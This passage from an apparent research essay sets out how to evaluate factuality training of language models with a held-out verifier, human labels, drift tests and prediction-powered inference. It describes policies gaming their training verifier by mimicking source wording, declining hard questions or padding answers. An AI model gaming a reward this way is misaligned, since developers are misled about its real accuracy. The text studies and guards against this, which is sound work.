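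All five verifiers nevertheless tended to accept unsupported claims that reused much of the document's wording and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most word overlap. A typical claim of this kind is a sentence copied from an encyclopaedia with one year changed.

A policy could learn to exploit this bias by writing in the standard phrasing of its likely sources, even if it answers from memory. All five verifiers, including those that often disagree, would then score its false claims higher. An average correlation can hide this weakness. In an artificial test by Hossain and colleagues, shared errors became concentrated in a group of judges with the same bias. The apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even as the full panel's majority decisions became less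 reliable.

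## What evaluation separates real gains from verifier-specific ones?

To tell real gains from verifier-specific ones, a developer needs a verifier that played no part in training and human labels on claims from both the starting model and the trained one. With these labels, the developer can measure how often each verifier accepts false claims from each model. A thorough evaluation on biographies would cost about $700 to $1,300 in human labour at published rates.

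The protocol has six steps:

1. Before training, choose a held-out verifier and fix every part of it.
2. Keep it away from the training data, the reward settings and the choice of checkpoint.
3. After training, score the starting model and several checkpoints with both verifiers.
4. Have people label a random sample of claims from the starting and final models, without knowing which model wrote a claim or what the verifiers decided.
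5. Compare each verifier's error rates on the two models' claims.
6. Report both verifiers' scores with the human estimate, claim counts, relevance and abstentions.

### Choosing the held-out verifier

The held-out verifier should use a different extractor, a judging model from a different family and a different evidence source, because any part it shares with the training verifier can cause the same errors in both. A developer who trains with VeriScore's instructions, a Llama judge and Google Search could evaluate with new extraction instructions, another company's model and a fixed collection of reference documents. For names and dates, the judge could also give its own answer before it sees the claim.

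The two verifiers will probably give different scores even before training, but this matters little because the test compares changes in score. A very noisy held-out verifier is a bigger problem because it makes real gains look smaller, so the developer should first try it on labelled claims from ordinary models. Those claims must be separate from the ones people label later. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) considers it cheating even to look informally at where the judge disagrees with the labels and then make a small change to its prompt, because the judge then looks more accurate on the labelled items than it is elsewhere.

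Committing to a verifier before training prevents the developer from trying several and reporting the most flattering result. The developer should record the verifier's exact model version, since companies update hosted models. Scoring all the checkpoints in one batch at the end avoids a version change partway through.

### Keeping it out of the developer's choices

The developer still has to choose a checkpoint, and the training verifier's score is a poor basis for this choice because it can keep rising while the policy gets worse. The developer can instead set the number of training steps in advance, or use a third verifier only to choose the checkpoint. If the developer uses the held-out verifier to choose, it is no longer held out for that run. The self-internalisation gap requires no extra verifier, but it requires a list of criteria for each question.

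The final test questions should also be new, preferably on new topics. When Lumer and colleagues optimised their research agent's instructions, the reward rose by 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to choose the winning version, but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. Two more runs with different random seeds gave gains of 0.130 and 0.112 on the same 500 tasks. The gap between the two sets of tasks ranged from 0.034 to 0.160, so a single run is weak evidence of how much selection inflates a score.

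### Scoring the same answers twice

Both verifiers should score the same stored answers, so that differences between questions or samples aren't mistaken for differences between verifiers. Half a dozen checkpoints would be enough to reveal a held-out score that peaks midway and then falls, as in some of the rubric experiments. A before-and-after comparison could miss this.

A strong judge can be expensive. Yang and colleagues' evaluation judge cost 20 times as much as their training judge, so they could afford to run it only at intervals. Scoring stored answers after training also prevents anyone from acting on the held-out scores during the run.

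Opposite trends in the two scores rule out a fixed bias, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors may also change with the policy. Human labels can test for this directly.

### What the annotators should see

People should label claims from both models' answers to the same questions, so that question difficulty affects both models equally. The claims must be sampled at random. Labelling only the claims on which the verifiers disagree would take less work, but it would miss every false claim that both verifiers accept.

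The annotators also need a list of claims that the training verifier's extractor didn't produce. Min and colleagues had freelancers correct a list of facts drafted by a language model, then had other freelancers label each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Giving such a list to the judging part of both verifiers lets a developer compare their false-positive rates. Comparing the list with each extractor's output also shows how many false claims the extractor skips.

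It is easy to hide the verifiers' verdicts from annotators, but harder to hide which model wrote an answer. When Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the tone of Llama-1's answers before and after factuality training, it rated the trained model's answer as less conversational in 31 of 40 cases. Annotators could learn to recognise that difference too. Shuffled claims, each rewritten to make sense alone, reveal less of the style, though annotators may sometimes need the surrounding text to understand a claim.

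### The drift test

An evaluation can measure the share of human-labelled false claims that each verifier accepts, separately for the starting and the trained model. Suppose there are 320 false claims from each model. The training verifier accepts 64 of the starting model's (20%) and 112 of the trained model's (35%), a rise of 15 points. The held-out verifier accepts 48 (15%) and 54 (17%), a rise of 2 points.

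If 45% of the trained model's claims are false, the rise added 6.75 points to the reported gain, as in the earlier example. A verifier that had accepted 35% of false claims all along would show no rise, because a constant bias cancels when the two rates are compared.

The held-out verifier acts as a control. Training may remove the obvious errors and leave subtle ones, which any verifier would accept more often.

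| Training verifier's false-positive rate | Held-out verifier's false-positive rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No sign of drift |
| Rises | Steady | The policy has adapted to the training verifier |
| Rises | Rises by a similar amount | A shared weakness, subtler remaining errors or mistakes in the human labels |
| Steady | Rises | The held-out verifier handles the new answers badly, so its own gain is inflated |

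Mistakes in the human labels cancel only if precision doesn't change much. Suppose annotators wrongly reject 3% of true claims, and a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones throughout. If true precision rises from 45% to 55%, the measured false-positive rate rises by less than a point. If precision rises from 45% to 85%, the measured rate rises by about 8.5 points even though the verifier hasn't changed, because mislabelled true claims now make up a larger share of the claims labelled false. A second annotator should therefore check every claim labelled false, whatever the verifiers decided.

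The same labels also show how often each verifier accepts true claims. The comparison should include this rate because a rise in it also increases the reported gain.

Reusing old error rates in the Rogan–Gladen correction can be unsafe even when a test finds no drift. Fiedler compared two models whose true scores on mathematics questions differed by only 0.3 points. For both judges, the difference in Youden's index between the models could have been due to chance. Correcting with shared error rates still put the slightly better model 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

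### How many claims are enough?

If people label n independent false claims and a verifier accepts a share r of them, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

With a false-positive rate r near 0.3 and n = 320 false claims, the uncertainty is 5 points. For the difference between two models with 320 false claims each, it is about 7 points, so a rise from 20% to 35% would be clearly detectable but a 5-point rise would not. When 45% of the trained model's claims are false, a 7-point uncertainty in the false-positive rate translates to about 3 points of uncertainty in the reported gain.

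Claims from one answer are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people may get several facts wrong, and a verifier that retrieves the wrong page may accept them all. The usual adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)c, where k is the number of false claims per answer and c is the correlation between the verifier's verdicts on them. With 12 false claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the variance roughly doubles and the 5-point margin of error grows to about 7. Labelling a few claims from each of many answers reduces the problem, but annotators then spend more time reading for each label. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions gives a confidence interval that accounts for the correlation.

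The more accurate the trained model is, the more answers people must read to find 320 false claims. The numbers in the table are approximate because they are based on FActScore's counts of incorrect facts, as reported by Tian and colleagues.

| Policy | False claims per biography, before and after | Questions needed | Biographies to label | Cost at $4 each | Time at 9 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
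| Llama-1 7B | 12.2, 3.8 | 86 | 172 | $688 | 26 hours |
| Llama-2 7B | 5.2, 2.0 | 160 | 320 | $1,280 | 48 hours |

The $4 estimate comes from Min and colleagues, who paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour. Tian and colleagues cite a consistent figure of about $2,000 for 505 biographies, along with the nine minutes per biography. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* reports a lower cost of $2 for a paragraph of about 21 facts, which took three to five minutes to check. Its annotators agreed on 74 to 85% of labels, compared with 88 to 96% for Min and colleagues. Spending less time per fact may have made the labels less accurate, but the paragraphs also came from different models and may have been harder to judge.

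These prices apply when one encyclopaedia article settles most claims. In the fact-checking study described earlier, checking claims from scratch cost about $7.50 each. At that rate, checking the roughly 3,800 claims in the Llama-1 row would cost almost $29,000. A developer whose questions cover open-ended topics could label fewer claims per answer, or run the human check on biographies only.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ruled out human evaluation because of its cost. They used 72 H100 GPUs for training and reward scoring, so human labels for a few hundred biographies would probably have added only modestly to their costs. Checking their other benchmarks would have cost more.

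### Estimating the size of the real gain

The drift test shows whether a verifier has become more lenient, but a reader also wants to know how accurate the policy is. Human labels alone can answer this, with a wide margin of error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with a large number of automatic verdicts:

estimate = verifier's average on all claims + average of (human label − verifier's verdict) on the labelled claims

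The second term measures the verifier's bias on this model's claims, so the estimate remains valid after drift. The estimate requires a random labelled sample and a verifier that nobody tuned on those labels.

Suppose the training verifier accepts 6,525 of 10,000 claims (65.25%) from the trained policy. People label another 400 claims drawn at random from the same set of answers. They accept 228 (57%), while the verifier accepts 270 (67.5%), which is 10.5 points higher. Subtracting this difference from the verifier's rate on the 10,000 claims gives an estimated human acceptance rate of 65.25 − 10.5 = 54.75%.

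The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences/400 + variance of the verdicts/10,000)

In this example, the verifier wrongly accepts 65 of the labelled claims and wrongly rejects 23. The variance of the differences is then 0.209, and the margin is 4.6 points if the claims are independent. The human labels alone give 57% with a margin of 4.9 points, so adding the 10,000 verdicts narrows the margin only slightly. The verifier's score alone has a margin of less than one point, but it is about 10 points too high.

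A refinement called PPI++ gives the verifier less weight when it is less informative. It starts from the human average and adds part of the difference between the verifier's averages on the large and the labelled sets: 57 + λ × (65.25 − 67.5). The value of λ that minimises the margin here is about 0.56, which gives an estimate of 55.7% with a margin of 4.1 points. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels this is worth:

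effective number of labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of labelled claims, N is the total, and ρ is the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and the human labels. In the example, ρ² is about 0.30, so the 400 labels are equivalent to about 560. Drift also makes the verifier less useful for this purpose. With the error rates from before training in the earlier worked example, ρ² would be about 0.49. Arawjo recommends at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2.

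To estimate the gain, the developer repeats the calculation for the starting model with a separate set of 400 labels and subtracts that result from the trained model's. At the earlier error rates, the starting model's margin would be about 4 points, and the margin on the gain about 6. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per model and reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. Thirty labels is a minimum for trusting the method, but the estimate would still be imprecise, with a margin of about 16 points on the 54.75%.

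Even when a judge agrees well with people, the correction can still be needed. Arawjo had six language models score 860 student essays on four topics, and their average score agreed fairly well with human ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.66). The uncorrected scores showed a significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002), but the human ratings of all the essays did not (p = 0.47). After correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

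Prediction-powered inference can still fail when the judge is very poor. On the biology questions where shared correction had reversed the order of Gemma and Qwen, PPI++ put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8. Fiedler recommends treating every estimate with caution in such cases. A developer could rely on the human labels alone, or improve the judge and start again with new human labels.

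### What short questions add

Questions with known answers are an easy check to run because they need no claim extractor or search. If the answers are names, numbers or multiple-choice options, a program can often mark them without a judging model. The developer should ask each question twice, once with "I don't know" allowed and once with an answer required. The first shows whether the policy abstains when it would otherwise be wrong, and the second shows whether it can answer more questions correctly than before.

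Short questions miss much of what happens in a long answer. Min and colleagues found that facts were less accurate later in a biography for all three models they tested. They suggest that the opening facts, such as nationality and profession, are more common in the training data, and that early errors lead to later ones. A policy might answer short questions about these basic facts correctly and still invent the last third of a biography. Short questions also can't detect padding or false claims worded so that an extractor skips them. Higher scores on short questions can support a claim of long-form improvement but can't establish its size.

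### What to report with precision

A precision score should come with the average number of true and false claims per answer. Tian and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-1, one on FActScore's preferences and one on the model's own confidence. Their precision on biographies was similar, at 81.2% and 78.3%, up from 56.8% before training. But the FActScore version raised the number of correct facts per biography from 13.8 to 14.8, while the confidence version cut it to 10.6, a loss of almost a quarter that precision alone doesn't show.

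Evaluations need to report the abstention rate separately because FActScore leaves abstentions out of its average. In the original evaluation by Min and colleagues, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of requests, and its score of 58.3% covered only the rest. A policy that learned to decline every difficult request could raise its score without writing better biographies.

Relevance also needs a separate measure, because an answer padded with irrelevant claims would pass both verifiers and the drift test. Annotators can mark the irrelevant claims, or people can compare whole answers.

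The report should also include:

- both verifiers' scores for the starting model, the final model and the checkpoints between them;
- each verifier's true- and false-positive rates on both models' claims, with intervals;
- the exact versions, prompts, evidence sources and scoring rules of both verifiers;
- how the developer chose the checkpoint and which verifier scores influenced that choice;
- how people sampled and labelled the claims, what evidence they used and how often they agreed.

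### Three versions for different budgets

The costs below are for biographies and exclude second labels and computing. The margins on the gain are based on an assumed standard deviation of 20 points in precision across biographies.

| Version | Work | Human labelling | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Score the same answers from the starting and final models with both verifiers; add short questions with known answers | None | The gain also appears under a verifier that the developer did not train on |
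| Middle | Add human labels for 50 answers from each model | About 15 hours, $400 | People confirm a gain, with a margin of about 8 points; the verifier shows no very large drift |
| Full | Add several checkpoints and enough labels to find at least 320 false claims from each model; repeat the training with other random seeds | About 26 to 48 hours, $700 to $1,300 for one run | The real gain is about this large, and the training verifier overstated or understated it by about this much |

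In the simpler version, the developer should also read a couple of dozen answers to catch obvious failures such as repetition or padding. Reading them can't reveal a moderate rise in accepted half-truths, and the second verifier may accept them too, so this version can't show how large the real gain is.

For policies like those in the previous cost table, the middle version could detect a rise of roughly 8 to 11 points in the false-positive rate, though the rise would have to be somewhat larger if errors within an answer are correlated. The full version is worth its extra cost mainly when the reported gain is small or the claimed advantage over another method is only a few points.

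### Doesn't a new evaluator break comparability?

If every paper used only its own held-out verifier, readers could not compare new results with earlier ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues give consistency with the literature as one reason for evaluating with the original VeriScore. A simple solution is to report scores from both the established verifier and a held-out one. The first allows comparison with earlier papers, and the second shows whether the gain depends on the established verifier. Readers choosing between methods should know if the two scores rank them differently.

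Developers can also publish their models' answers. Anyone with a new verifier could then score old and new methods together, without retraining the old ones or copying figures from an earlier paper, as Liu and Wang had to.

A held-out verifier stops being held out once other developers train on it, so benchmark organisers would need to introduce a new one from time to time and rescore the stored answers with it.
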